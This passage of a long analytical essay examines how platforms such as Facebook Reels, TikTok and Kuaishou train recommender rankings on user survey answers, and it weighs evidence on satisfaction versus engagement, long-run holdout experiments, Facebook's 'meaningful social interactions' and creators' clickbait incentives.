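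A question that fails this test may still be useful for ranking, because predicting which people will return is a different task from finding the videos that make a given person more likely to return. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that the company used the question about interests on Facebook Reels and saw retention improve.

### From answers to a ranking rule

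To use the new question in ranking, Bakhshi and colleagues had to estimate answers for videos the survey hadn't covered. They estimated the probability *p* of a positive answer with a logistic regression, the same form as the probes researchers fit to embeddings. They counted "likely" and "very likely" as positive and "unlikely" and "very unlikely" as negative, and left out neutral answers because including them made the model worse. The model's inputs include the platform's existing engagement predictions, recent engagement rates, facts about the video, the user's history with similar content, and signs of negative feedback.

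This model has no hidden layers, and training it doesn't update the platform's main model. The survey answers therefore change how the system combines information it already has, but not the embeddings or shared layers that produce its engagement predictions.

The ranking rule adjusts a video's usual score in two cases:

- If *p* is above 0.76, the video gets a fixed boost *α*.
- If *p* is below 0.38, the video loses *β* × (0.38 − *p*).

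Videos between the two thresholds keep their scores. The team set the upper threshold so that 80% of the predicted positives were correct, and the lower one so that 60% of the predicted negatives were. Judged by the survey answers, about four in ten demotions are therefore mistakes, but the penalty is small when *p* is just below the lower threshold.

The paper doesn't publish *α* and *β*. With invented values of 0.05 and 0.5, the rule could work like this:

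| Video | Usual score | *p* | Adjustment | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat clip | 0.70 | 0.30 | −0.04 | 0.66 |
| Film trailer | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Puncture repair | 0.64 | 0.80 | +0.05 | 0.69 |

The order reverses. But if a habitual user has a *p* above 0.76 for every video, every score rises by the same amount and the order doesn't change. The rule affects the order only when some of a user's videos cross a threshold and others don't, or when several fall below 0.38 by different amounts.

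The team tested the rule for 14 days on a large platform. These are the main changes they reported, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Outcome | Estimated change | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030% | 0.004% to 0.056% |
| Communication activity | +0.052% | 0.013% to 0.091% |
| Likes | +0.169% | 0.069% to 0.269% |
| Skips | −0.188% | −0.273% to −0.103% |
| Reported content | −1.36% | −1.47% to −1.25% |
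| Negative feedback | −1.527% | −1.622% to −1.432% |
| "Not interested" feedback | −2.6% | −3.9% to −1.3% |

The paper gives these figures as percentages in one place and as percentage points in another, but sessions per user can only change by a percentage. The increase is three extra sessions per 10,000, and the interval nearly reaches zero. The falls in reports and negative feedback are much larger and more certain. However, the regression already used signs of negative feedback as inputs, so demoting videos that showed those signs, without any survey data, might have achieved some of the same reduction. The researchers didn't test this. They also list only the outcomes that changed significantly, which don't include whether people found the videos more worthwhile.

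### Choosing a question because it predicts return

Platforms often try several wordings and keep the one whose answers correlate best with something they already measure. Cunningham and colleagues report that several platforms had at least one survey model that correlated with long-term retention, but that other questions didn't, and that the result depended on the wording and on how the platform defined retention. In 2024 they knew of no clear public evidence on this, but the Meta study now provides some for the short term.

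A question chosen this way serves the platform's goal, but whether it also serves the user depends on why people return. In the two-trait example, suppose that "worth your time" measures reflective value *q* perfectly, and that answers about returning measure whatever brings people back. If people return in proportion to 0.4*q* + 0.8*t*, where *t* is temptation, answers about returning have a correlation of only 0.447 with *q*. If people return in proportion to 0.8*q* + 0.4*t*, the correlation is 0.894. In both cases, the question about returning predicts return better than "worth your time" does, so a team that selects questions by how well they predict return would choose it without learning which case it is in.

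The wording "how likely are you to return?" makes this worse, because it calls for a forecast, and people can forecast behaviour they regret. The owner of the smart pantry could truthfully say they were very likely to eat Doritos tomorrow. A good video can also remove the reason to return, since someone who has just mended a puncture doesn't need another puncture video the next day. The Meta data are some evidence against that last worry, because answers about returning agreed most closely with answers about "worth your time" for subjects such as learning and DIY.

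Bakhshi and colleagues argue that the two goals align. Users state their intentions directly, so the platform doesn't have to guess them from ambiguous behaviour, and the ranking is easier to interpret. In the live test, retention and engagement rose while reports, skips and negative feedback fell. If the new ranking had brought people back by exploiting their impulses, complaints might have risen too. The researchers conclude that this kind of ranking can resolve long-standing trade-offs between growth and responsibility.

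The fall in complaints is evidence that the feed contained fewer videos people disliked. It is weaker evidence about videos that people enjoy at the time and regret later, since these may draw few complaints, as with Twitter's "See less often" button. Next-day return doesn't reliably identify these videos either. In the model by Agarwal and colleagues, late returns are the ones that indicate usefulness because the impulsive pull of a session fades first, and a person who comes back within a day may still feel that pull.

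Bakhshi and colleagues were more careful about long-term value in the final version of their paper than in the first. In the 2025 preprint, they wrote of capturing longer-term intentions and advancing both platform growth and user experience. In the 2026 version, they limited the evidence to next-day return and a 14-day test, and said that these don't establish longer-run value to users. They also listed the risk of "optimizing for retention at the expense of well-being" in the ethics checklist, but didn't address it in the discussion.

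Cunningham writes that platforms often choose questions by comparing the answers with internal measures of quality and sensitive content, which leads to awkward questions such as whether a post is "good for the world". Cunningham and colleagues add that a platform can use an innocuous question found this way to justify a more controversial intervention. The platform then uses the answers to pursue its own idea of good content, which may also differ from the user's.

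Even when a model is trained on survey answers, the effect on retention can determine how much influence those answers get. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020) report in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* that Facebook trained a model to predict which posts users would call "bad for the world" and demoted those posts. Objectionable content became less visible, but people also opened Facebook less often. The team then tried a version that demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. This version left more objectionable posts in people's feeds but did not reduce visits, and Facebook approved it. A spokesman told the reporters that the company never changes News Feed solely because of the effect on time spent.

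## Ranking systems trained on survey answers

Platforms have ranked by predicted survey answers for years. YouTube was doing so by 2019, and Facebook tried it on political posts in 2020. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe already used item-level surveys. YouTube has since deployed a system that learns how to combine predictions of short-term behaviour to maximise long-term satisfaction (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024, *Learned Ranking Function*).

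The systems below differ mainly in which parts of the recommender learn from survey answers. The answers may train a small model that only rescores videos, or they may change the layers that represent viewers and videos.

### A light layer over existing predictions

Each day, Meta asks viewers in a random selection of sessions on Facebook Reels, its short-video feed, how well a video matches their interests. Meta turned the answers into yes-or-no labels and weighted them to correct for sampling and non-response. In January 2026, it described a model that predicts the answers.

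The main ranking model for Reels predicts many kinds of engagement. The survey model, which Meta calls a lightweight layer, takes those predictions as inputs, along with new features that describe the viewer's behaviour and the video's content. Like the rule Meta built on its question about returning, this layer leaves the main model unchanged.

How much such a layer can learn depends on its inputs. In the two-trait example, it could learn little about reflective value from predicted likes alone, but predictions for likes and finishing together would be enough. Meta's extra features may supply information that the engagement predictions lack. But the survey layer can't use information in the main model's hidden layers that affects none of that model's predictions.

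Meta compared the new model with the rules of thumb it had used to guess people's interests. *Precision* is the share of predicted matches that viewers also rated as matches, and *recall* is the share of viewer-rated matches that the model predicted.

| | Old rules | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Precision | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall | 45.4% | 66.1% |

These figures imply that viewers rated about 39% of the videos as matches. Calling every video a mismatch would have been correct about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the old rules were. Out of 1,000 surveyed videos, the old rules would have picked about 370, of which about 180 were matches. The survey model would have picked about 410, of which about 260 were matches. The survey model is clearly better, though more than a third of its picks are still wrong.

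Meta uses the model's output in the ranking formula, which gives a modest boost to videos with high predicted interest and lowers the scores of those with low predicted interest. It also uses the output earlier, in retrieval, to re-rank the list of interests the system holds for each viewer, so that the search for candidate videos starts from better guesses about what the viewer likes.

The larger change in retrieval comes from *knowledge distillation*, which means training one model on another model's predictions. Meta trains its retrieval models using the survey model's predictions as labels. Only a few viewers answer the survey, but the survey model can score any video for any viewer, so the retrieval models get plenty of training examples. This training changes the retrieval models' representations. It also addresses the risk that a retrieval model trained only on clicks would drop the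 puncture video before the ranking stage.

However, the retrieval models can't learn more about people's interests from these labels than the survey model has learned, and they also learn its mistakes. Because the survey model takes engagement predictions as inputs, engagement still affects the labels.

In a live test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ratings fell by 6.84%. Total engagement rose by 5.2%, and violations of Meta's content rules fell by 0.34%. If a high rating means the same as a match in the offline figures, the 5.4% rise is about two more high ratings per 100 answers. The rise in engagement is surprisingly large, since most changes to mature recommenders move engagement by a fraction of a percent. Meta doesn't define total engagement or give confidence intervals. It also reports results only for the model as a whole, so the separate contributions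 of the ranking formula and the retrieval models are unknown.

### Separate survey models

TikTok gave its survey answers a network of their own. One of its two surveys offers the options "I like it", "Neither like nor dislike it" and "I don't like it". The other asks whether a video is suitable for TikTok and, if the answer is no or "only for 18+", asks for the reason, such as sexual or violent content. Yu and colleagues trained a model with a head for each complaint, and the ranking formula became

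score = Σ *w*ᵢ × P(complaint *i*) + scores for likes, shares and other actions.

The model passes embeddings of the viewer, the video and its author through three layers trained only on survey answers. These layers can keep information that engagement predictions leave out, but they have far fewer examples to learn from than layers shared with engagement tasks. The embeddings appear to come ready-made from elsewhere in TikTok's system. If so, the layers cannot recover information that the embeddings lack.

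Yu and colleagues also improved the model by adding modules that adjust its layers to each viewer's circumstances. The most informative features for these modules were language, region and device. These describe the viewer more than the video, so it is unclear whether the model got better at ranking videos or at predicting which viewers complain.

The team found that the AUC for the survey about sexual content rose from 0.753 to 0.796 with the new modules. The team also calculated the AUC separately for each user and averaged the results, which measures only how well the model orders videos for the same person. This average rose from 0.668 to 0.676. The two results aren't fully comparable, because few people answer more than one survey and the team had to use reports and dislikes for the second. Still, much of the improvement seems to have come from distinguishing between people, which doesn't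 help to order one person's feed.

After the launch, reports fell by 1.75%, dislikes by 2.57% and "inappropriate" answers by 2.06%. The new modules raised long-term retention by 0.01%, as measured in an experiment that turned them off for some users.

Pinterest has used ratings for a narrower purpose, training an image-quality model on ratings of 5,000 Pins, the images that people save on the site. That dataset would be tiny for learning individual tastes, but a model of image quality has to learn only one score per image. Under Cunningham and colleagues' definitions, a survey result averaged over an item's raters counts as a quality score. A ranking system can use such a score to move a blurred photograph down for everyone, but not to predict which viewers would like a particular sharp one. Pinterest also worked with UC Berkeley and the Integrity Institute on a guide to ranking signals other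 than engagement, as reported in Search Engine Land's *Pinterest shares algorithm insights as it shifts focus to non-engagement signals*.

### Kuaishou's learned ranking formula

Survey answers affect more of the model in Kuaishou's system, EASQ. That model is EMER, a transformer that ranks videos. *An End-to-End Multi-objective Ensemble Ranking Framework for Video Recommendation* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced EMER to replace a hand-made formula that multiplied functions of the predicted watch time, likes and other actions.

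EMER processes all the candidate videos for a request together, about 500 of them, and gives each a single score. Its inputs for each video are the engagement predictions from a larger upstream model and the video's rank on each prediction. It is trained partly on viewers' actions, to rank videos that drew several positive actions above videos that drew one, and those above videos that drew none.

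EMER also learns from the upstream predictions. If the upstream model gives video A a higher chance of a like than video B, EMER treats this as a label in favour of A. This provides a label for every candidate, including those nobody saw. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *DrEM* that errors in the upstream predictions therefore enter the ranker twice, as inputs and as labels.

Huang and colleagues place EASQ at this stage too. The "main model" in descriptions of EASQ is therefore a learned ranking formula with its own layers and representations. Survey answers can change those layers and representations, but the design gives them no way to update the upstream model that predicts engagement.

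### The adapter and the stopped gradients

Li and colleagues start from a layer of the ranker that multiplies its input **x** by a table of weights:

**h** = *W*₀**x**.

Alongside it, they add an *adapter*, a much smaller path that learns from survey answers:

**h**ₐ = *BA***x**.

Here *A* compresses the input to a few numbers and *B* expands them again. This method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), is common in fine-tuning language models. If *W*₀ had 512 rows and 512 columns, it would contain 262,144 weights. An adapter that compresses the input to eight numbers would have 8,192, about 3% as many. Having fewer weights to train helps when fewer than one view in 10,000 comes with a survey answer.

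The ranker then splits into two branches. Each has its own group of experts, and each receives its own version of the representation:

main branch: **h** + stop(**h**ₐ)

survey branch: stop(**h**) + **h**ₐ.

The stop operation lets numbers through unchanged but prevents training from adjusting whatever produced them. Both branches therefore receive the same numbers and differ only in which layers their training can adjust. The main branch can use what the adapter learned from the survey, and the survey branch can use what the main layers learned from engagement, but neither can alter what the other learned.

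The main branch outputs a score *y* for each video, and the survey branch outputs a score *s*. The app ranks videos by *y* alone. The training loss is the sum of three losses, each of which compares pairs of videos.

| Loss | What it compares | What it updates |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour loss | Videos that drew more and less engagement | Main layers and main experts |
| Survey loss | Videos with better and worse answers | Adapter and survey experts |
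| Preference loss | Videos with better and worse answers | Main layers and main experts |

The stopped gradients thus shield the main layers from the survey loss but not from the survey answers. The answers reach the main layers through the preference loss, which Li and colleagues adapted from *direct preference optimisation*, a method for training chatbots on people's choices between two replies. For a video with a better answer (+) and one with a worse answer (−), it is

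loss = −ln σ( 0.1 × [ ln(*y*⁺/*y*⁻) − ln(*s*⁺/*s*⁻) ] ).

Chatbot training usually uses a frozen earlier copy of the model in place of *s*, to keep the new model from drifting too far from the old one. In a recommender that learns continuously, a frozen copy would soon be out of date, so EASQ uses the current survey branch instead.

This loss always pushes the main branch to raise *y*⁺ relative to *y*⁻. The survey branch affects only how hard it pushes, in proportion to

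σ( 0.1 × [ ln(*s*⁺/*s*⁻) − ln(*y*⁺/*y*⁻) ] ).

Suppose the main branch scores both videos equally. The factor is 0.535 if the survey branch favours the better-rated video by four to one, and 0.465 if it favours the other video by the same ratio. The push is only 15% stronger in the first case, because the multiplier of 0.1 shrinks the difference. The main branch therefore learns almost directly from the survey answers, and the survey branch's predictions have little effect on this loss.

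The equations stop the survey loss at **h** but not at the input **x**, so the loss could pass through the adapter and change the ranker's input embeddings. However, Li and colleagues describe the main model's parameters as protected, so the production code may block this route. It is also unclear where the pairs come from. At Kuaishou's rates, a viewer would on average watch more than 20,000 videos before answering two questionnaires, so most pairs presumably either compare different people's answers or treat unanswered videos as a middle category. If they compare different people, the model may partly learn who gives generous answers.

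### What the tests of EASQ show

Li and colleagues removed one part of the system at a time. Removing the adapter, which left the survey branch with a representation it couldn't adjust, caused the largest drop in both the behavioural and survey measures. Replacing the groups of experts with single experts also reduced performance, as did removing the preference loss.

For this ranker, adjusting the engagement-trained representation with an adapter worked better than simply putting a survey head on top of it, which is useful evidence for platforms considering the simpler approach. But the adapter also feeds the main branch, so removing it takes parameters and information away from both branches. The team could have isolated the effect of the survey answers by keeping an adapter of the same size and training it on engagement.

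The researchers also compared EASQ with other ways of using the survey answers, all built on EMER and trained on the same data. They measured the normalised discounted cumulative gain of the top five videos, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when videos with good answers are ranked first.

| Use of the survey answers | First feed | Second feed |
|---|---|---|
| As labels for the ranker itself | 0.335 | 0.347 |
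| Through an additional prediction head | 0.348 | 0.355 |
| Through a model that fills in missing answers (SAQRec) | 0.358 | 0.356 |
| Through an adapter and a preference loss (EASQ) | 0.373 | 0.378 |

The order makes sense, but the differences may be less certain than they look. Li and colleagues report hit rates on the first feed, meaning the share of lists with a good video in the top one, five or ten places. For the first and third methods, all six hit rates are exact multiples of 1/32. They may therefore come from as few as 32 lists, in which case one list could account for a difference of three percentage points.

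When Li and colleagues gave more weight to the preference loss, which is based on survey answers, the ranking of surveyed videos improved at first and then got worse. They suggest that a high weight weakens what the model learns from behaviour. The model may also have begun to fit the quirks of a small number of answers.

The live test lasted seven days and covered 5.1% of the main traffic.

| Outcome | First feed | Second feed |
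|---|---|---|
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.929% | +0.531% |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.652% | −1.129% |
| Time in the app | +0.401% | +0.344% |
| Watch time | +0.563% | +0.456% |
| Videos viewed | +0.634% | +0.840% |
| Likes | +0.497% | +0.243% |
| Shares | +2.177% | +2.052% |
| Seven-day retention measure | +0.042% | +0.043% |

The control group used the existing ranker without EASQ. EASQ adds its own experts and other new parts as well as survey answers, so some of the improvement may come from a larger or better-designed network. A third group with the same network but shuffled survey answers would have shown how much.

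Separate evidence suggests that the new ranker orders videos differently. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (Shao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well EMER's and EASQ's rankings agreed with each of eight upstream predictions, on a scale where 0.5 means no agreement and 1 means the same order.

| Predicted action | EMER, no survey answers | EASQ |
|---|---|---|
| Watch time | 0.667 | 0.598 |
| Long view | 0.731 | 0.668 |
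| Share | 0.706 | 0.666 |
| Click | 0.706 | 0.672 |
| Follow | 0.684 | 0.661 |
| Complete view | 0.640 | 0.631 |
| Like | 0.688 | 0.682 |
| Comment | 0.686 | 0.703 |

EASQ agreed less with seven of the eight, and the gap was widest for watch time. Watch time still rose in the live test because people watched more videos. The average time per video, calculated by dividing watch time by the number of videos viewed, fell by about 0.1% on the first feed and 0.4% on the second.

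Shao and colleagues then improved EASQ without adding any survey answers. Their version outputs both a score and an uncertainty for each video, and learns to assign higher uncertainty to videos on which the engagement predictions disagree, such as one with a high predicted watch time but few predicted likes. Training gives more weight to pairs with high uncertainty, because easy pairs, on which all the predictions agree, would otherwise dominate.

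On the surveyed videos, the new weighting raised the same top-five measure from 0.375 to 0.408. This gain is larger than the one from SAQRec to EASQ, though the two comparisons may use different data. A platform seems able to bring its ranking closer to survey answers partly by changing how it weights the engagement labels it already has.

### Do satisfaction and engagement rise together?

The table compares the systems with published live results.

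| System | Question asked | Where the answers enter | Parts that learn from them | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2020 | Whether a post was worth your time | Ranking of political posts | Model that predicts the answers | Misinformation views −12% in 15 days |
| TikTok, 2024 | Whether you liked the video; whether it is suitable for TikTok | Ranking formula | Separate survey network | Reports −1.75%, dislikes −2.57% |
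| Facebook Reels, 2026 | How well the video matches your interests | Ranking formula and retrieval labels | Light layer and, through its predictions, retrieval models | High ratings +5.4%, low ratings −6.84%, engagement +5.2% |
| Kuaishou's EASQ, 2026 | Whether you are satisfied with the video | Inside the learned ranking formula | Adapter, survey experts, and the ranker's main layers and experts | Satisfied answers +0.5% to +0.9%, time in app +0.3% to +0.4% |

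In both 2026 systems, satisfaction and engagement rose together. Li and colleagues take this as a sign of sustained value to users, and Meta presents better matching as a way to increase engagement and retention. The results show that a platform can improve both at once, but they are much weaker evidence that improving satisfaction usually improves engagement.

One reason published results show satisfaction and engagement rising together is the way companies choose what to launch. Suppose a company tests 60 changes, and their effects on satisfaction and engagement are normally distributed around zero with a correlation of −0.5, so changes that raise one tend to lower the other. About 30 changes would raise satisfaction, and about 10 of those would also raise engagement. If the company launched and published only those 10, every published result would show both rising.

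Real launch decisions are less strict, but the same kind of selection occurred when Facebook chose a weaker demotion of "bad for the world" posts after the stronger version reduced visits. Companies also have little reason to write papers about systems they decided not to use.

The design of these systems also makes it likely that a successful one will raise both engagement and survey scores, whatever the relationship between the two across all the rankings a platform could use. Meta's survey layer takes engagement predictions as inputs, so its scores will tend to favour videos that also do well on engagement. EASQ keeps its behaviour loss throughout training, and that loss penalises the ranker for putting a less engaging video above a more engaging one. Kuaishou gets no survey answers about videos that people skip immediately, so its survey covers only videos that had already held the viewer's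 attention.

Different measures of engagement can also move in opposite directions. He and colleagues tested a version of EMER that used ordinary predictions of likes and follows. In offline tests, it did better than the old formula on every kind of interaction. In the live test, time in the app rose 1.24%, but likes fell 1.6%, follows 7.9% and shares 10.8%.

The team explains the reversal with an example. A viewer has 20 seconds left and three videos to choose from, which last 20, 10 and 5 seconds and have interaction probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4. Ranking by probability puts the longest video first, which takes all 20 seconds and yields 0.8 expected interactions. Ranking by probability per second puts the two shorter videos first and yields at least 1.1. After the team divided each interaction prediction by the predicted watch time, likes, follows, comments and shares all rose in the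 main feed, but likes still fell by 0.27% in a second feed. A company would have called the first version a success for engagement if it reported only time in the app, and a failure if it reported only follows.

To find out how satisfaction and engagement are related, researchers would need the results of every survey-based change a company tested, including those it rejected. They could then count how many of the changes that raised satisfaction also lowered engagement. In the example with a correlation of −0.5, two out of three would.

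## What long-run experiments and internal records show

Launch tests usually last a week or two, as they did for Kuaishou's survey-trained ranker and Meta's question about returning, but a new ranking may then run for months or years.

A change that increases impressions (the number of posts shown) at first can reduce them later if it makes more users quit. For example, suppose a new formula shows more clickbait. Users who stay on the platform see 0.5% more posts, but the share of users who quit each month rises from 2% to 2.05%. Compared with the old formula, total impressions are 0.45% higher after one month, about equal after ten months, and 0.7% lower after two years. A two-week test would probably miss the increase in quitting. With 100,000 users in each group, about 1,000 per group would quit anyway and the new formula would add about 25, while chance alone typically produces a difference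 of about 45 between the groups.

Other effects are slow too. Viewers may need months to learn that they can no longer trust the thumbnails, and creators need time to change what they make.

### Two results that reversed

Facebook once ranked posts for a random group of users with fewer quality terms, the parts of the ranking formula that lower the scores of low-quality posts. Staff called this group the "minimal integrity holdout". Switching off the terms for clickbait and "ad farms" had the biggest impact. After one month, these users were more active than other users by most measures, with about 0.4% more impressions. After two years, they were less active overall.

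Cunningham and colleagues take the one-month result from a 2019 internal document in an archive of leaked Facebook files. The document may be "Deep Dive On Minimal Integrity Holdout", which *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, lists in its index of published documents. The two-year result comes from page 311 of *Broken Code*, a 2023 book by Jeff Horwitz, the Wall Street Journal reporter who first wrote about the leaked files (Hendrix, 2023). Cunningham and colleagues don't say how large the later fall was, so it's unclear whether it outweighed the early gain.

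YouTube saw the opposite pattern when it lowered the ranking scores of videos that it classified as "trashy" or "tabloid-style". Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above that of a holdout group. A team that judged the change on watch time after three weeks would have dropped it. Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube executive, described the result in a 2017 book by John Doerr (p. 164). An executive's success story is weaker evidence than a published experiment.

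Both companies changed the ranking formula but not the training labels. The same prediction models probably also served the holdout users and everyone else, so these results provide little evidence of how a different label would have changed the models over two years.

### What happens without engagement ranking

Several platforms have kept some users on a feed that is mostly in order of time. These users spent less time on the platform and returned less often, and the differences lasted for months or years. Cunningham gives this as the reason why platforms rank by engagement. Cunningham and colleagues list the public results:

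| Experiment | Length | Effect of the near-chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | 10 days | Time spent −3%, and still falling at the end |
| Facebook, 2020 | 3 months | Time spent −20% on average |
| Instagram, 2020 | 3 months | Time spent −10% on average |
| Twitter, users held back from 2016 | Years | About 38% fewer impressions a day |

The two Facebook results may differ because the feeds weren't the same, but the 2018 figure was plainly not the final one.

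These experiments removed more than engagement predictions. The ordinary feeds also used quality terms, and some of the chronological feeds kept a few filters. In the 2020 experiments, the chronological feeds raised the share of impressions from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views* attributes the increase to losing the ordinary algorithm, which demotes sources that repeatedly share misinformation. So some of the drop in time spent may be due to worse posts rather than to the missing predictions.

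Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) report in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* that Facebook users with a chronological feed saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends. Political attitudes did not change significantly on either platform.

Cunningham (2023) points out that the null result from the 2020 experiments is limited, because participants answered the main survey after about six weeks on average and the change affected only their own feeds, not those of their friends and family. The experiments could rule out effects larger than about 0.03 standard deviations on hostility between the parties. He guesses that the effect on society as a whole could be 10 or 20 times what such an experiment measures. If so, an effect just too small to detect could amount to between 0.3 and 0.6 standard deviations, compared with a rise of 1.1 in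 the US over 40 years. He still doubts that social media caused most of that rise, partly because hostility had been growing for 20 years before social media existed.

An algorithm's effects may also continue after it is turned off, as in the 2023 experiment on X. The researchers suspected that these lasting effects explained the earlier null results, according to PsyPost (2026).

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

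Facebook introduced the like button in 2009, and likes became the most important signal of a post's value, according to the Shorenstein Center's *Facebook Friends?* (2018). In January 2018 the company announced a different measure, "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, which gave points for likes, comments and replies to event invitations. The number of points depended on the type of interaction and the relationship between the people involved, so a comment from a close friend could count differently from a stranger's.

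The company gave users' well-being as its reason. In *Hard Questions* (2017), published a month earlier, Facebook promised more meaningful interactions and less passive consumption, even if engagement fell somewhat in the short term. Internal documents seen by Metz, a reporter for CNN Business, suggest another motive. In late 2017, people were liking, commenting and resharing less, and Facebook devised MSI quickly in response. The two motives are compatible, but a measure made of likes and comments would directly address that decline.

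MSI was mainly a new set of weights on actions that Facebook could already record. It may also have required new predictions, such as of event replies, in which case the models would have changed too. The public documents don't show whether it did.

In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people and compared those who had the new ranking with a group kept off it for six months. The two groups did not differ in general well-being. If the groups were equal in size, a survey this large could detect an average difference of about 0.02 standard deviations, so the test was large enough to find a modest effect on the people in it. In another 2018 test, 0.5% more people gave the highest satisfaction rating. A 2019 document describes the results for satisfaction and relevance as barely significant or not significant.

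But the survey couldn't measure all of MSI's effects. The policy was supposed to increase conversation between friends, and most of the holdout group's friends had the new ranking. If those friends commented more, the holdout group received more comments too. Both groups also saw posts from publishers who were adapting to the new formula.

Publishers have told platforms that ranking changes affect them in ways that tests on individual users don't capture. One response was to copy other people's popular posts. In 2019 Facebook found that people outside the US, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular American pages and groups for Black, Christian and Native American users. They mostly reposted material that had already drawn high engagement. Facebook's analysis doesn't show how many of them would have done the same under the old ranking formula.

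Facebook employees proposed acting against such "manufactured virality". Time reports that they expected this to reduce neither logins nor likes on other posts. After hearing Mark Zuckerberg's feedback, the team gave the plan a lower priority than projects with a clearer benefit.

Facebook also had to keep revising what counted as meaningful. The internal papers published by Gizmodo in 2022 include a plan to stop awarding MSI points for bullying, spam-like comments and posts that fish for engagement. Others discuss reducing the effect of angry reactions and of stickers in comments. In each case, people could produce the recorded action without much of the friendly conversation it was meant to stand for.

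Several platforms found that posts with long chains of reshares, or with many predicted reactions further down the chain, tended to be low quality. An undated internal document, *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, describes a one-month test in countries at risk of violence that compared removing the downstream-share component of MSI with two limits on resharing. Each variant went to about 1% of users, so publishers would have had little reason to change what they posted. In 2021 Facebook stopped ranking political posts higher for predicted comments or shares, reversing part of its 2018 policy for those posts.

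### How a label changes its own training data

Creators' responses turn the choice of a label into a loop:

1. Engineers train a model on a label, such as whether a viewer clicks.
2. The ranking gives more views to items with high predictions, and the items it rarely shows collect few labels.
3. Creators look at their view counts and make more of whatever did well.
4. The next model trains on viewers' reactions to this new mix.

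Suppose a fifth of new videos are clickbait and the ranking gives each of them twice as many views as a video that isn't clickbait. Creators then change what they make until the mix of new videos matches the mix of views in the last round.

| Round | Clickbait among new videos | Clickbait among views |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 33% |
| 2 | 33% | 50% |
| 3 | 50% | 67% |

If a small holdout group gets a feed that ignores the predictions, half of its views in the third round are clickbait, because half of the new videos are. The figure for everyone else is 67%, so the experiment shows a difference of 17 percentage points. Without the ranking, everyone would still be at 20%, so the full effect is 47 points. Running the experiment for longer doesn't reveal the full effect, because both groups choose from the same supply of videos.

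The same reasoning applies to the Facebook holdout. Its members saw more clickbait than other users, but creators were still making posts for a platform that penalised clickbait for almost everyone else. Removing the penalty for everyone could have had worse effects than the holdout suggests.

By the third round, two thirds of the training records are about clickbait, up from one third, so the ranking has changed the data used to train the embeddings. A model with limited capacity may then get better at distinguishing clickbait videos from each other and worse at distinguishing good repair advice from bad.

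Friendships can change in a similar way. In "Is Ranking Good?", a 2018 slideshow published by Gizmodo, a Facebook employee accepted that usage drops immediately when ranking is turned off. But the employee argued that ranking also gives people little reason not to add friends they have little in common with, since those friends' posts will rarely appear. Over time, the employee argued, friend requests come to mean less, and people share fewer personal things with their larger audience. Colleagues disagreed in the comments. A test that reorders a few people's feeds can't resolve the disagreement, because the participants already built their friend lists under ranking.

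### A model of creators and clickbait

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, work out what creators would do if they cared only about being shown. Each creator makes one item and chooses its quality *x* and its amount of clickbait *y*. In the simplest version,

creator's cost = *x* + *γy*

engagement = *x* + *y*

viewer's utility = *x* − *y*/*t* + *α*.

The cost of clickbait relative to quality is *γ*, which is less than 1. The viewer's tolerance for clickbait is *t*, and *α* is the value to the viewer of an item made with no effort. Viewers refuse any item that gives them negative utility, and the platform shows the most engaging item the viewer will accept. A creator earns 1 when the platform shows their item.

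Take two creators, free clickbait (*γ* = 0), and *t* and *α* both equal to 1. The creators have to vary their effort at random, since a rival could narrowly beat any predictable choice. The equations then give these averages for the item shown:

| Platform ranks by | Quality | Clickbait | Engagement | Viewer's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0.67 | 1.67 | 2.33 | 0 |
| Quality | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
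| Nothing (random choice) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Ranking by engagement leads creators to invest in quality, but each unit of quality lets them add a unit of clickbait before viewers leave, which cancels all the benefit to viewers. Immorlica and colleagues prove that choosing content at random is always better for viewers if they all have the same tolerance for clickbait and *α* is positive. With two kinds of viewer, either method can be better.

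In this model, good content has more clickbait than bad content, because its quality keeps viewers from leaving. The maker of an excellent puncture repair video would give it a title like "You've been fixing punctures WRONG". The researchers looked for this pattern in the Twitter audit data, using an author's anger as a proxy for clickbait and favourites as a proxy for quality. The correlation was positive but weak, at 0.13 in the engagement feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. This is a poor test of the model, because anger may attract favourites by itself.

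In the example, when the effort that clickbait takes (*γ*) rises from 0 to 0.5, the average quality of what viewers see falls from 0.67 to 0.14, because creators spend more of their effort on clickbait. Immorlica and colleagues therefore suggest that platforms might improve quality by publishing their ranking formulas, which would save creators the work of finding out how to game them. But viewers wouldn't benefit in this example. Their utility is about 0.08 when clickbait takes effort and zero when it takes none, because creators offset all the extra quality with more clickbait.

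When viewers differ greatly in their tolerance for clickbait, each creator aims at one group and has less to gain from quality. With ten widely separated groups and clickbait that takes no effort to make, average quality is at most 0.1 under engagement ranking, compared with 0.67 under quality ranking. With enough groups, a platform can get less engagement by ranking for engagement than by ranking for quality, which can't happen when all viewers have the same tolerance.

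In the model, viewers know what an item is worth before they accept it. Real viewers often find out after they click, so clickbait could leave them worse off than the model predicts. On the other hand, the model leaves out that many people who make repair videos like being useful. No platform can rank exactly by quality, because nobody logs *x*, but Immorlica and colleagues suggest that a rough version based on users' feedback might still be worthwhile.

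### Is coming back a sign of value?

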